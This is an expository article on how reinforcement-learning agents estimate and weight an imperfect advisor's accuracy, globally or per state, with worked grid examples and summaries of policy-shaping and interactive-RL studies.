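# State-Dependent Models of Advisor Competence in Reinforcement Learning

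## How a reinforcement learner uses an advisor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the agent gradually learns to favor the actions that bring the most reward. Learning this way requires many attempts, and on a real robot each one takes time and may break something. An advisor, which here means any source of guidance besides the environment's reward, can reduce the number of attempts needed. It might be a person, a sensor, or a program that already has some skill at the task. Advisors make mistakes, so the agent needs to estimate how much to rely on them. The simplest methods use a single number for the whole task. A state-dependent model of advisor competence lets the estimate vary with the situation, so the agent can rely on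 its advisor in some situations and ignore it in others.

### States, actions and values

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

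For example, a robot moves on a floor of six squares, in two rows of three. The squares are the states, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Moving into the top right square earns a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, or episode. Every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

The value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Next to the goal, the move into it is worth 10. One square further back the same 10 arrives a step later, so the best move there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a square further back again it is worth 8.1. With a letter for each square, the values of the best moves are:

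| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A: 9 | B: 10 | Goal |
| D: 8.1 | E: 9 | F: 10 |

A robot that knew these numbers would only have to pick the action with the highest Q in each square. It starts without them, and Q-learning is a way to find them. The robot keeps a table of estimates, all zero at first, and after every move it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

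Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to close. Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot moves from A to B and then into the goal. The move from A earns nothing and leads to a square whose entries are still zero, so its entry stays at 0. The entry for the move from B rises to 5. On a second trip by the same route, the entry for "right" in A rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 and the entry for "right" in B rises to 7.5. The effect of the goal's reward spreads back only one square per trip, which is why tasks with a single distant reward take so long to learn.

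The robot also has to try moves that currently look poor, since an untested entry may be wrong. The usual method is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q. Larger tasks have too many states for a table, so a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the values instead.

### What an advisor can tell the agent

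An advisor can give evaluative feedback, which judges the agent's last action as right or wrong, or action advice, which recommends the next action. It can also demonstrate the task while the agent records the sequence of states and actions. Najar and Chetouani use the word "advice" only for signals that the advisor can give without performing the task, which excludes demonstrations.

The amount of information in advice depends on its form. If the robot in square B moves left and hears "wrong", three possible actions remain. If it hears "go right", only one remains, provided that the advisor knows the way. A demonstration covers a whole route but omits squares the demonstrator never visited.

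An advisor's feedback on an action can also depend on how the agent has behaved before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain green squares. The experimenters scripted the dog's behaviour so that every worker judged the same step, the start of a safe but roundabout path, on a scale from −50 to 50. Workers who had earlier watched the dog walk straight through the green squares gave the step 9.8 on average. Those who had already seen it take the roundabout path gave −18.3, and those who had seen it take the shortest path gave −10.8. A negative judgement can therefore mean that the action was worse than the advisor had come to expect from the agent, and an agent that treats each judgement as a fixed label on the action will count some of these as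 mistakes by the advisor.

### Where advice enters learning

In a Q-learner, rewards feed the values and the values determine the choice of action. An advisor can act on any of these.

The most direct method turns the advisor's judgement into a number and adds it to the reward. The agent then learns as before, and praise spreads backwards through the table just as the goal's 10 did. This can make collecting praise worth more than reaching the goal. Suppose that a person gives the robot 3 points for every move towards the goal and says nothing when it steps away. Going straight from A to the goal earns 3 + 0.9 × (3 + 10) = 14.7. Shuttling between A and B for ever earns 3 points every second step, a discounted total of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the robot will shuttle. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles and note that earlier researchers often ran into them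 when they treated human feedback as reward.

Advice can go into the value estimate instead. The researchers Knox and Stone, whose work Najar and Chetouani describe, fitted a model H(s, a) that predicts how much reward a person would give for each action, and added it to the agent's own estimate:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β H(s, a)

The weight β shrinks over time. In this reading, a judgement applies to one action and not to the actions before it. Knox and Stone compared discount factors for the human signal and found that zero, which stops a judgement from affecting earlier actions, worked best.

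The remaining option is to let the advisor influence only the choice of action, while the agent learns from whatever reward follows. The simplest version, which Najar and Chetouani call decision biasing, alters none of the agent's internal values. In other versions, the agent applies the formula above only when choosing an action, or follows its model of the advisor with a set probability and its own policy the rest of the time. Policy shaping also belongs here. It multiplies the agent's policy by one inferred from feedback and, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains, assumes that feedback is correct with a fixed probability C.

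### Why an agent with a reward can outgrow bad advice

Suppose that an advisor always recommends "down" in square B, where the right move is "right". A robot that takes this advice lands in E, two moves from the goal, and its entry for "down" in B settles at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the robot also tries "right" occasionally, its entry for "right" rises to 10. From then on, the robot's table correctly gives "right" a higher value than the advisor's choice. The update uses only the reward and the robot's own estimates, not the advisor's recommendation.

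Tabular Q-learning has been proven to converge to the true values with probability 1 if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, how the agent explores does not otherwise matter, so advice that only steers exploration does not prevent convergence as long as these conditions hold. A robot that always obeys in B violates them. It never tries "right", so its entry for that move stays at zero and it keeps taking the detour after the advisor has left. If the advisor's points are added to the reward, the table converges to the values of the wrong task for as long as the points keep coming.

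Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, tested how far a learner can outperform its advisor. A language model wrote the advice, a program for a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The only reward comes at the end. The program has eight sub-skills, and the researchers replaced one or two at a time with random actions. During training the agent acted randomly with probability ε/2, followed the advice with probability ε/2, and otherwise acted on its own value estimates. As ε fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the advisor's share of the moves dropped from a quarter to one in forty. Following the advice alone gave a return of about 0.56 when the walk to the door was random and about 0.2 when the search for the box was random. The agent reached returns near 0.9 in both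 cases, though it needed most of the training run in the second. An agent with no advice stayed near zero.

The same experiments also show a drawback of copying the advisor. The agents discussed so far started from an estimate of how promising each state was, with no preference among actions. When Kadkol and Wong instead pretrained the agent on the advisor's own actions, returns began high, collapsed to near zero between 500,000 and a million steps, and had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 after two million, even with only one sub-skill spoiled. The design probably makes the learner look better than it would with a systematically wrong advisor, because the errors were random actions, which vary from visit to visit and are sometimes right. A systematic error pushes the agent the same way on every visit.

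A learner also needs time to outgrow an advisor, and the task may not allow it. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) moved the goal of a grid task every ten episodes and gave a Q-learner an advisor that recommended the best action with a fixed probability and the worst one otherwise. The learner followed all the advice it received. The advisor helped only when its availability and accuracy were both at least 60%. The average reward was 9.23 when both were 100% and −14.85 when both were 20%, compared with −15.83 without an advisor. The rewards were accurate throughout, but the goal moved again before the learner could make use of them. Advice may not help on an easy task either. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in a simple version of the video game *Kangaroo*, the agent learned near-optimal play alone, and imperfect advice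 given in advance could make it worse.

Some agents have no reward signal at all. In the problem that MacGlashan and colleagues study, a human trainer supplies all of the feedback, and the agent tries to learn the behaviour that the trainer has in mind. Repeated feedback can still reduce random error. If the trainer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five judgements on the same action is right about 84% of the time. Repetition does not correct systematic error. If the trainer wrongly approves of "down" in square B on every visit, the agent has no reward-based values, such as 10 and 8.1, to compare and so detect the mistake.

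### One belief or several

A reinforcement learner can keep one estimate of its advisor's accuracy or a separate estimate for each kind of situation. The difference matters when the advisor's competence varies. For example, a driving instructor who has taught in one city for twenty years but has never driven on ice might be right 95% of the time on dry streets and 30% of the time on ice, while sounding equally confident on both. If nine lessons in ten are dry, a pupil who keeps a single estimate of her accuracy will arrive at about 88.5%. That is a little too low for dry streets and almost three times too high for ice, where mistakes are most dangerous.

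Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, studied advisors who understood only part of a task. Twenty people, most with little or no experience of robots, helped a robot arm sort objects into two boxes. They knew that the robot had to go to an object, pick it up and carry it to a box, but not that the correct box depended on weight, which the robot could measure and they could not see. In simulation, random advice about the box harmed learning. To reduce this harm, the researchers gave the robot a self-confidence parameter, β. The robot followed its own learned policy with probability β, and otherwise followed its model of the human's advice. β stayed at zero for the first seven episodes and then rose in steps of 0.2. With this parameter, the simulated robot slightly outperformed one that learned alone. With human participants,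 the robot reached the maximum score after a median of 11 or 12 episodes, depending on the kind of input, compared with 16.5 without help.

In these experiments β depended on the episode but not on the state, although the researchers note that it could vary between states. As β rose, the robot discounted good advice about picking up the object just as fast as bad advice about the box. This probably did little harm, because they had timed the rise to the point where the robot usually had a reasonable policy of its own. It would do more harm in a longer task, where the robot still had some skills to learn when the advisor's errors became apparent.

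Learning a separate belief about the advisor for every state takes a lot of evidence. The same participants also taught the robot to mix a cocktail, a task with 648 states, in sessions of ten episodes with at most 30 steps each. Even if a person had commented on every step and no state had come up twice, more than half of the states would have received no comment.

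## One accuracy number for the whole task

Policy shaping describes an advisor by a single probability C that her feedback agrees with the optimal policy. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Policy Shaping* with an algorithm called Advise, which treats each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about whether the action was the best one in that state. Researchers who work on policy shaping call C "consistency", but "accuracy" is a safer word because an advisor can consistently repeat the same mistake.

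### From labels to a policy

Let D be the number of "right" labels on an action in a given state, minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad before any labels arrived, the probability that it is good is

C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

An advisor labels an action "right" with probability C if the action is good and 1 − C if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by C / (1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same factor, so only the difference D between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels matters. At C = 0.8 the factor is 4, so starting from even odds, one net "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. At C = 0.5 the factor is 1 and labels don't change the odds. Below 0.5, a "right" label lowers them.

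The formula judges each action separately, so several actions in one state can be good. Griffith and colleagues went on to assume that the advisor has exactly one best action in mind, which makes a label on one action informative about the others too. The weight of an action a is then

C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(the sum of D over the other actions)

Advise multiplies this weight by the probability that the agent's own policy gives to the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot from the six-square floor is in square B, next to the goal, and its own policy gives the move into the goal a probability of 40% and the other three moves 60% in total. An advisor with C = 0.8 has approved the move into the goal twice and has not commented on the others. The weights are 0.64 for that move and 0.04 for each of the others, so its probability rises to 91%. Under the first formula, which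 allows for several good moves, it would rise only to 56%.

### Pac-Man, Frogger and human teachers

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three older methods that convert labels into numbers: reward shaping (added to the reward), action biasing (added to the values only when choosing an action) and control sharing (some choices follow the labels alone). They used small versions of the video games *Pac-Man* (a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost) and *Frogger* (a 4 × 4 grid with two cars), and a program acted as the advisor. They scored each method by how much more reward it earned over 300 episodes than the same learner without feedback, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain.

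When the advisor labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best competing method scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the advisor labelled every action but was right only 55% of the time, Advise performed about as well as the unaided learner, scoring −0.01 and 0.02, while control sharing fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man. The older methods let the advisor's influence grow with every label, regardless of how accurate the labels were. With labels on half of the actions, 80% of them correct, action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man, scoring 0.25 against 0.13.

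The comparison favoured Advise because the researchers gave it the true value of C and the simulated advisor made mistakes at the same rate in every state, as the model assumes. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the program with 26 volunteers and set C to 0.7 as a guess. The volunteers labelled the moves in videos of Pac-Man games. Over 1,000 games on two boards, an agent without a teacher averaged 426 and 354 points. It averaged 462 and 413 with the volunteers' labels, compared with 444 and 372 with labels from a simulated teacher. The simulated teacher knew one winning policy and marked every departure from it as wrong, including moves that would also have won.

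### A noisy channel and a mistaken advisor

Advise does not allow for the kind of mistakes the simulated teacher made. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person "knows the right answer" and that noise in the feedback channel corrupts some of the labels, as when a finger slips onto the wrong button. Such errors are independent, so they average out over many labels. On a good action, D grows by 2C − 1 per label on average. At C = 0.6 that is only 0.2 per label, but after 100 labels D will be around 20 and the formula will give a probability of about 0.9997. As long as C differs from 0.5 and labels keep coming, the agent eventually finds the optimal policy. This holds even for an advisor who is usually wrong, provided the agent knows it, because D then falls on good actions and the agent treats the fall as approval.

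Errors are not independent when a person does not know the answer. In the robot sorting experiment, for example, a volunteer who wrongly believed that blue objects belonged on the left might well have made the same mistake with every blue object. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence is only an approximation, because a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

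Systematic error undermines the convergence argument because the argument depends on how accurate the labels are for each action, and the agent has only an average. An advisor might be right about 95% of all state-action pairs and reliably wrong about the other 5%. The agent would then be correct to use C = 0.95. But on the misjudged pairs, every new label moves D further in the wrong direction, and the agent's confidence in the mistake approaches certainty.

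### An advisor with two accuracies

An advisor might be right 95% of the time in states familiar to her, which make up 90% of the agent's visits, and 20% of the time in states new to her. An agent that keeps one accuracy number for the whole task will correctly estimate it as 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. The table gives the probability that an action is good after three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones.

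| State | Advisor's accuracy there | Agent using C = 0.875 | Agent using the accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the advisor | 95% | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| New to the advisor | 20% | 0.997 | 0.015 |

The pooled accuracy number does almost no harm in familiar states. In new states, three approvals leave the agent nearly certain that an action is good when it is almost certainly bad. The advisor approves a bad action 80% of the time in new states, so all three labels on a bad action will be approvals about half the time. For a good action, this happens less than 1% of the time.

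A more cautious value of C does not solve the problem. At C = 0.6, three approvals give a probability of 0.77 in both kinds of state, which discards most of the advisor's information about familiar states and is still far too high for new ones. A single C also makes her approval count the same way everywhere, in favour of an action if C is above 0.5 and against it if C is below 0.5. She needs a C above 0.5 in familiar states and below 0.5 in new ones.

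The figures in the last column assume that her errors are independent. If she always repeats her first verdict, three approvals carry no more information than one, and the correct probabilities are 0.95 in familiar states and 0.2 in the others. The pooled agent's 0.997 is then too high in both, though only slightly in familiar states.

The agent's own experience does not always outweigh the labels. Cederborg and colleagues had their agent choose actions by Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/τ), with the temperature τ fixed at 1.5. In square B the move into the goal is worth 10 and the move down is worth 8.1, so a robot that has learned both values exactly prefers the goal by about 3.5 to 1. A single mistaken approval of the move down, weighted at C = 0.875 under the one-best-action rule, favors that move by 7 to 1. The robot will then take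 the detour about twice as often as the direct route, even though its values are correct. After a net three mistaken approvals it will take the detour almost every time. A learner whose own policy becomes more decisive with experience can recover if the labels stop, but if they continue, its preference for the goal and the labels' weight against it both keep growing.

### Estimating the number during learning

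Griffith and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent has the wrong value of C. With a true accuracy of 0.8, assuming 0.55 removed nearly all of the benefit of feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning, though they warn that overestimates can lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are scarce. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, found much greater harm when they fixed C at 0.8 for simulated trainers whose true accuracy differed widely from it. This is probably because some of their trainers were right as little as 20% of the time. Assuming 0.8 for such a trainer reverses the meaning of the feedback, whereas assuming 1.0 for an advisor at 0.8 only exaggerates good evidence.

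Their remedy was to estimate C while the agent learns. For each state-action pair, the algorithm begins with the probability that the action is optimal according to the agent's own policy, and combines it with the labels to get an updated probability, P. It then estimates the trainer's accuracy on that pair as

C = (P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels) / number of labels

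The algorithm alternates between updating P from the new C and updating C from the new P. Suppose an action has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones. The formula gives a C of 0.74 if P is 0.9, and 0.26 if P is 0.1. The agent therefore judges its trainer partly against its own values, which are least reliable in the states where it has the least experience.

The algorithm has a separate estimate for every state-action pair that has received labels. It then merges these into one running average per trainer, giving more weight to pairs with more labels and larger learned values. In a 5 × 5 Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each commented on a fifth of the moves, all eight estimates converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer. With a single trainer, one who was right 20% of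 the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent had learned to reverse the less accurate trainer's labels.

The average is a sensible choice for trainers like these, whose accuracy was the same in every state, because it pools scarce evidence. For the advisor in the example, it would settle near 0.875, depending on which states she labelled. If the agent began to spend half its time in states that were new to her, her average would drop to 0.575, and the agent would trust her less in familiar states even though her judgement there had not changed. Yamagata and colleagues mention separate estimates for groups of states as future work, to detect a trainer "who becomes unreliable only in certain situations".

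A single C is riskier in larger tasks, because the agent has to extend the labels to states where nobody has given any. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to predict whether an action is good. They built C into the network's loss function, so that a label known to be 75% reliable affects training less than a certain one. They tested the method on a simulated two-joint robot arm and flipped labels at random at the same rate in all states. Averaged over 100 random settings of the learning parameters, the method clearly outperformed a deep Q-network without feedback when all labels were correct. At 75% accuracy its lead was not statistically significant, and at 60% it did slightly worse than no feedback, also not significantly. Because the network might overfit the noisy labels, they also limited its output to a band around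 0.5. The band was equally wide in every state and narrowed during training until the feedback had no effect.

### Trust that falls with time

That narrowing band belongs to an older approach, which does not model the advisor's accuracy and instead reduces her influence as the agent gains experience. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of combining a learned model of a person's feedback with ordinary reinforcement learning, on the task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. In one version, the agent followed the model of the person with probability 1 in the first episode, and the researchers multiplied that probability by 0.98 after each episode, so it fell to a half after 34 episodes and to about 13% after 100. Three of the four methods that beat the unaided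 learner on both total and final reward had a weight that shrank this way, and none of the worst four did.

Knox and Stone argued that the advisor's influence has to decay if the best policy for the task is to stay the same. They allowed for decay with time or with repeated visits to the same or similar states, and used the first in their experiments. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a similar method, in which the agent learns a second set of values from the advice and adds them to its own with a weight that reaches zero before training ends. Good advice sped up learning, and the agent still approached the optimal policy. The weakness is that someone has to fix the decay schedule in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the agent may waste samples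 on bad advice and use good advice for too little time.

Such a schedule limits the damage from systematic error, which Advise cannot do, but its timing does not depend on where the errors are. The agent would follow the advisor from the example on every step of the first episode, including in new states, where four-fifths of her judgements are wrong. A hundred episodes later it would follow her on about one step in eight, including in familiar states, where she is still right 95% of the time.

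The self-confidence parameter in the robot sorting task, which rose with the episode number, had the same limitation. Koert and colleagues wrote that self-confidence should reflect how far the robot's learned policy had converged. The robot already counted its visits to each state and used the counts to set its learning rate and exploration rate, but not its self-confidence. The human participants adjusted more selectively. In their second round, the median number of inputs about which box to choose fell from 29 to 21, and the median number of explicit "I don't know" answers rose from 5 to 11.5. Neither change was statistically significant with 20 people.

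Knox and Stone later made the advisor's influence vary between states. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), a person can give feedback at any point during learning. Feedback raises a number between 0 and 1 for the features of the current state, and the number decays when there is no training. The model of the person then has more influence in states that resemble those with recent feedback. On the car task and a pole-balancing task, agents with this rule earned more reward than the unaided learner, but three runs per condition were too few to show that the difference was significant.

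This rule measures how recently the advisor has commented on a state, not whether she was right. If she comments often in states that are new to her, perhaps because the agent is struggling there, she will have the most influence where she is least accurate. Some later algorithms use more direct evidence of accuracy. REPaIR, for example, judges feedback by the reward that followed. Others, such as LUNAA, set trust in action advice separately for each state.

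### Reliability as a hidden variable

An agent can also infer an advisor's reliability from the advice itself and revise the estimate up or down. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) does this for action advice in tasks where the agent cannot observe everything, such as the position of a target it has to catch. The paper calls the advisor a suggester and describes its reliability by a number λ. The probability that the suggester recommends action a in state s is proportional to e^(λQ(s, a)). If three actions have Q-values of 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 0 recommends each equally often, one with λ = 1 recommends the best action 67% of the time, and one with λ = 5 does so 99% of the time. The agent does not know λ, so it assigns a probability to each of five possible values (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every suggestion.

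For example, suppose the agent starts with a probability of 20% on each of the five values of λ, and the suggester recommends the worst of the three actions. A random suggester would do that a third of the time, one with λ = 1 would do it 9% of the time, and the others would almost never do it. The agent's probability that she is random rises from 20% to 76%. If she had recommended the best action, it would have fallen to about 9%.

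In a pursuit game called Tag, an agent without suggestions scored −10.7 per trial on average. An agent that inferred the suggester's quality, λ, scored −8.0 with a poor suggester (λ = 1) and −2.8 with a good one (λ = 5), matching an agent that was given the correct λ from the start. With the poor suggester, an agent that wrongly assumed λ = 5 scored −9.7, and one that obeyed every suggestion scored −13.7. When agents had to ask for suggestions and the suggester was random, the inferring agent asked 0.33 times per trial and the agent that assumed λ = 5 asked 21.6 times. All of these agents had a model of the game and computed the value of every action before play began. A reinforcement learner doesn't have these values at the start, so it could not recognise a bad suggestion as quickly.

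The general form of the model would allow reliability to depend on the state, because the probability that the suggester changes from one λ to another can depend on where the agent is and what it does. In the version that Asmar and Kochenderfer tested, this probability depends only on the present λ. At each step the suggester keeps her λ with probability 0.95 and otherwise switches to one of the other four at random. Allowing for these switches helps the agent quickly notice when a suggester gets tired, but without new suggestions, its belief about λ drifts most of the way back to even odds in about 33 steps, roughly the length of one trial. They suggest reliability models that respond to context as future work.

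The chance of a correct suggestion does vary between states in one sense, because it depends on the differences between action values. If the three actions were worth 50, 40 and 30 instead of 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 1 would almost always recommend the best one. The model therefore predicts the best advice where the choice of action matters most, whether or not the suggester has ever seen such a state.

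An advisor with two accuracies would look to this agent like one whose reliability keeps changing. When the agent entered states that are new to her, it would need a few bad suggestions to lower its estimate. When it returned to states she knows, it would start with a low estimate and need a few good suggestions to raise it. If the two kinds of state alternated quickly, the estimate would settle somewhere in between. The agent also could not learn to do the opposite of what she recommends, because the lowest λ it considers is 0, which means random advice.

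One experiment did include a suggester with local knowledge, a simulated sensor in Tag that recommended a direction only when the target was within two squares of certain walls and the agent was outside that zone. The inferring agent scored −7.35 with its help, compared with −10.77 without suggestions. The sensor gave no suggestions otherwise, so the agent did not have to work out where to ignore it.

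## Estimating accuracy for each state or region

Unlike the sensor in Tag, people often keep advising in states where they are less accurate. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, measured how accuracy varies by state on the car task that Knox and Stone also used.

### Human accuracy on the car task

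Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning took part. Using key presses, ten of them judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten told it to accelerate left or right next. All participants had half a second to respond at each step and could choose not to. The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, so the researchers could mark every piece of advice as correct or incorrect. They divided the car's position and velocity into 20 intervals each, which gave 400 states. They had explained the solution to the participants beforehand, so probably few of the errors came from not understanding the task.

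Participants' action advice was right 94.9% of the time, and their evaluative feedback was right 48.5% of the time. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) used these rates to build simulated advisors. Participants recommended an action on 47% of steps and evaluated one on 27%. Feedback that is right 48.5% of the time is nearly useless to an agent that uses policy shaping, because each "right" label multiplies the odds that an action is good by 0.94.

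The researchers also mapped each group's accuracy state by state. Action advice was least accurate in the middle of the map, where the best action switches between left and right. The accuracy of feedback varied widely between states, with no obvious pattern.

Bignold and colleagues explain both maps by delay. A late recommendation reaches the agent in the next state, where the best action is usually the same except near the switch, so the recommendation is usually still correct. But a late judgement applies to the agent's next action, which is often different if the agent is untrained. The overall accuracy of feedback fits this explanation. Participants approved of about 66% of the actions they judged. If their labels were unrelated to the actions, and the car chose the best of its three actions a third of the time, about 45% of the labels would be correct, which is close to the measured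 48.5%.

The errors in action advice therefore cluster in one region, but the errors in feedback do not seem to. Each map is based on ten people and 400 states, so some of the patchiness in the feedback map may be due to chance. Participants in both groups also advised less often in the middle of the map than at its edges, so the agent received the least action advice per visit in the states where that advice was least accurate.

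### What a separate number for each state costs

The most direct way to represent this variation is to replace the single accuracy C in the policy-shaping formula with C(s), the probability that the advisor's feedback is correct in state s. This would suit the advisor who is right 95% of the time in states she knows and 20% of the time in new ones, but the agent has to estimate C(s) from evidence.

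Suppose that the agent can check each label and find out whether it was right. To estimate an accuracy p to within 0.1 either way, with 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × p (1 − p) / 0.1²

checked labels. This comes to 96 when p is 0.5, 61 when p is 0.2 and 18 when p is 0.95. The agent does not know p in advance, so it has to plan for the worst case. For the 400 states of the car task, that is about 38,000 labels. A person who gave one label every half-second would need more than five hours without a pause, and the car would have to visit all states equally often, including some that it can hardly reach.

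Checking is also harder than the calculation assumes. Bignold and colleagues knew the best policy, but a learning agent does not, so it has to judge the labels by its own values, as Yamagata and colleagues' algorithm does, or by later rewards. Both can mislead it early in training. Advisors also tend to comment on the parts of a task they know and neglect the rest, as Bignold, Cruz and colleagues note in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021). The agent then gets the fewest labels in the states where it most needs to check the advisor.

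### Borrowing evidence from other states

An agent can reduce the number of labels it needs by starting from the advisor's overall accuracy and moving away from it as evidence about a particular state arrives. Statisticians call this partial pooling. A simple version is

estimate = (m × global accuracy + correct labels in the state) / (m + labels in the state)

The number m sets how strongly the agent relies on the advisor's global accuracy. With m = 10, the agent behaves as if it had already seen ten labels in every state, with the advisor correct at her overall rate. The advisor in the example has a global accuracy of 0.875. The table shows how the estimate changes if her share of correct labels in each state matches her true accuracy there.

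| Checked labels in the state | Estimate in a familiar state (true value 0.95) | Estimate in a new state (true value 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 13 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

In familiar states the estimate is good from the start. In a new state it falls below 0.5 only after about 13 checked labels, and until then the agent counts her approval in favour of actions that are mostly bad. With policy shaping, the agent can later correct this mistake because it stores the net label count D and applies its current estimate of her accuracy each time it chooses an action. Once the estimate drops below 0.5, the agent also reverses how it interprets all her earlier labels in that state. But if 40 of the 400 states were new to her, the agent would need about 520 checked labels to bring the estimate below 0.5 in all of them.

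A smaller m makes the agent lose trust after fewer labels. For this advisor, the number of labels needed is about 1.25 × m, so m = 2 would require three and m = 50 would require 63. A smaller m also causes more false alarms in familiar states. With m = 0, the estimate drops to zero if the first label in a state is a mistake, which would happen in about 18 of the 360 familiar states. With m = 10, it would take eight mistakes in a row to push the estimate below 0.5.

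The agent can also fit m to the data, an approach known as empirical Bayes. If G is the global accuracy and V is the variance of the advisor's accuracy across states, the matching value is

m = G (1 − G) / V − 1

An advisor who is equally accurate everywhere has V = 0, so m is infinite and the agent should use the global figure alone. With G = 0.875, m = 10 suits an advisor whose accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.1 between states. The advisor in the example varies much more. Her V is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.75², or about 0.051, which gives m ≈ 1.2. The estimate in a new state would then fall below 0.5 after two labels, instead of the 13 needed with m = 10. Estimating V takes fewer labels than estimating every C(s). Two checked labels in each of several hundred states would show whether her mistakes cluster in particular states more than chance predicts.

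Researchers already use partial pooling to estimate the reliability of people who label data. In *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025), an expert's trust score is (correct answers + 1) / (answers + 2), which is the formula above with m = 2 and a global accuracy of 0.5. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from people's comparisons of emotional content, estimates a separate reliability for each annotator on each dimension of emotion. Because some annotators provide few comparisons, it starts from a prior equivalent to roughly ten correct answers and two wrong ones. *PEBS* (2026) applies the empirical version to people who rate the answers of language models, on the grounds that a model fitted to everyone's ratings together matches an average rater who may not exist.

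The same objection applies to an advisor's average over states. Partial pooling assumes that her accuracy in most states is near 87.5%, but it isn't near that in any state. An agent that knew she had two levels of accuracy, and how common each was, could learn much faster. One wrong label would raise the probability that a state is new to her from 10% to 64% and lower her expected accuracy there to 47%. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent reasons similarly about a fixed list of possible reliabilities, but it estimates her reliability at the present moment instead of in a particular state. The drawback of this approach is that someone has to supply the list of possible values.

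### Choosing the unit

The agent can also save labels by estimating accuracy for groups of states. With 20 groups of 20 states, the car task would need at most about 1,900 checked labels instead of 38,000. However, grouping introduces errors that more labels cannot remove. If a group contains 15 states familiar to the advisor and five that are new to her, the estimate for the group will settle at 0.76, which is too low for the 15 and far too high for the five. Statisticians call this a trade-off between variance, the random error of an estimate based on few labels, and bias, the error from treating different states as the same.

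The best groups of states follow the boundaries of the advisor's competence, which may differ from those the agent would draw. In the car task, the best action changes when the velocity passes zero. Grouping by velocity would isolate the states where people's advice was worst, while grouping by position would spread them across nearly every group. In Koert and colleagues' sorting task, two groups would have been enough, because the participants knew how the robot should handle an object but not which box it belonged in.

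When the boundaries between regions aren't known in advance, the agent has to find them. Some methods group states with a clustering algorithm such as K-means. Others learn features of states or demonstrators from data, and *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) applies a learned encoding to stored advice. Learned features let the agent estimate accuracy in states where it has no labels. But if the features leave out whatever makes a state unfamiliar to the advisor, the agent will give familiar and unfamiliar states the same estimate, however many labels it collects. For example, a driving pupil whose features describe the shape of the road but not its surface could never learn that the instructor is unreliable on ice.

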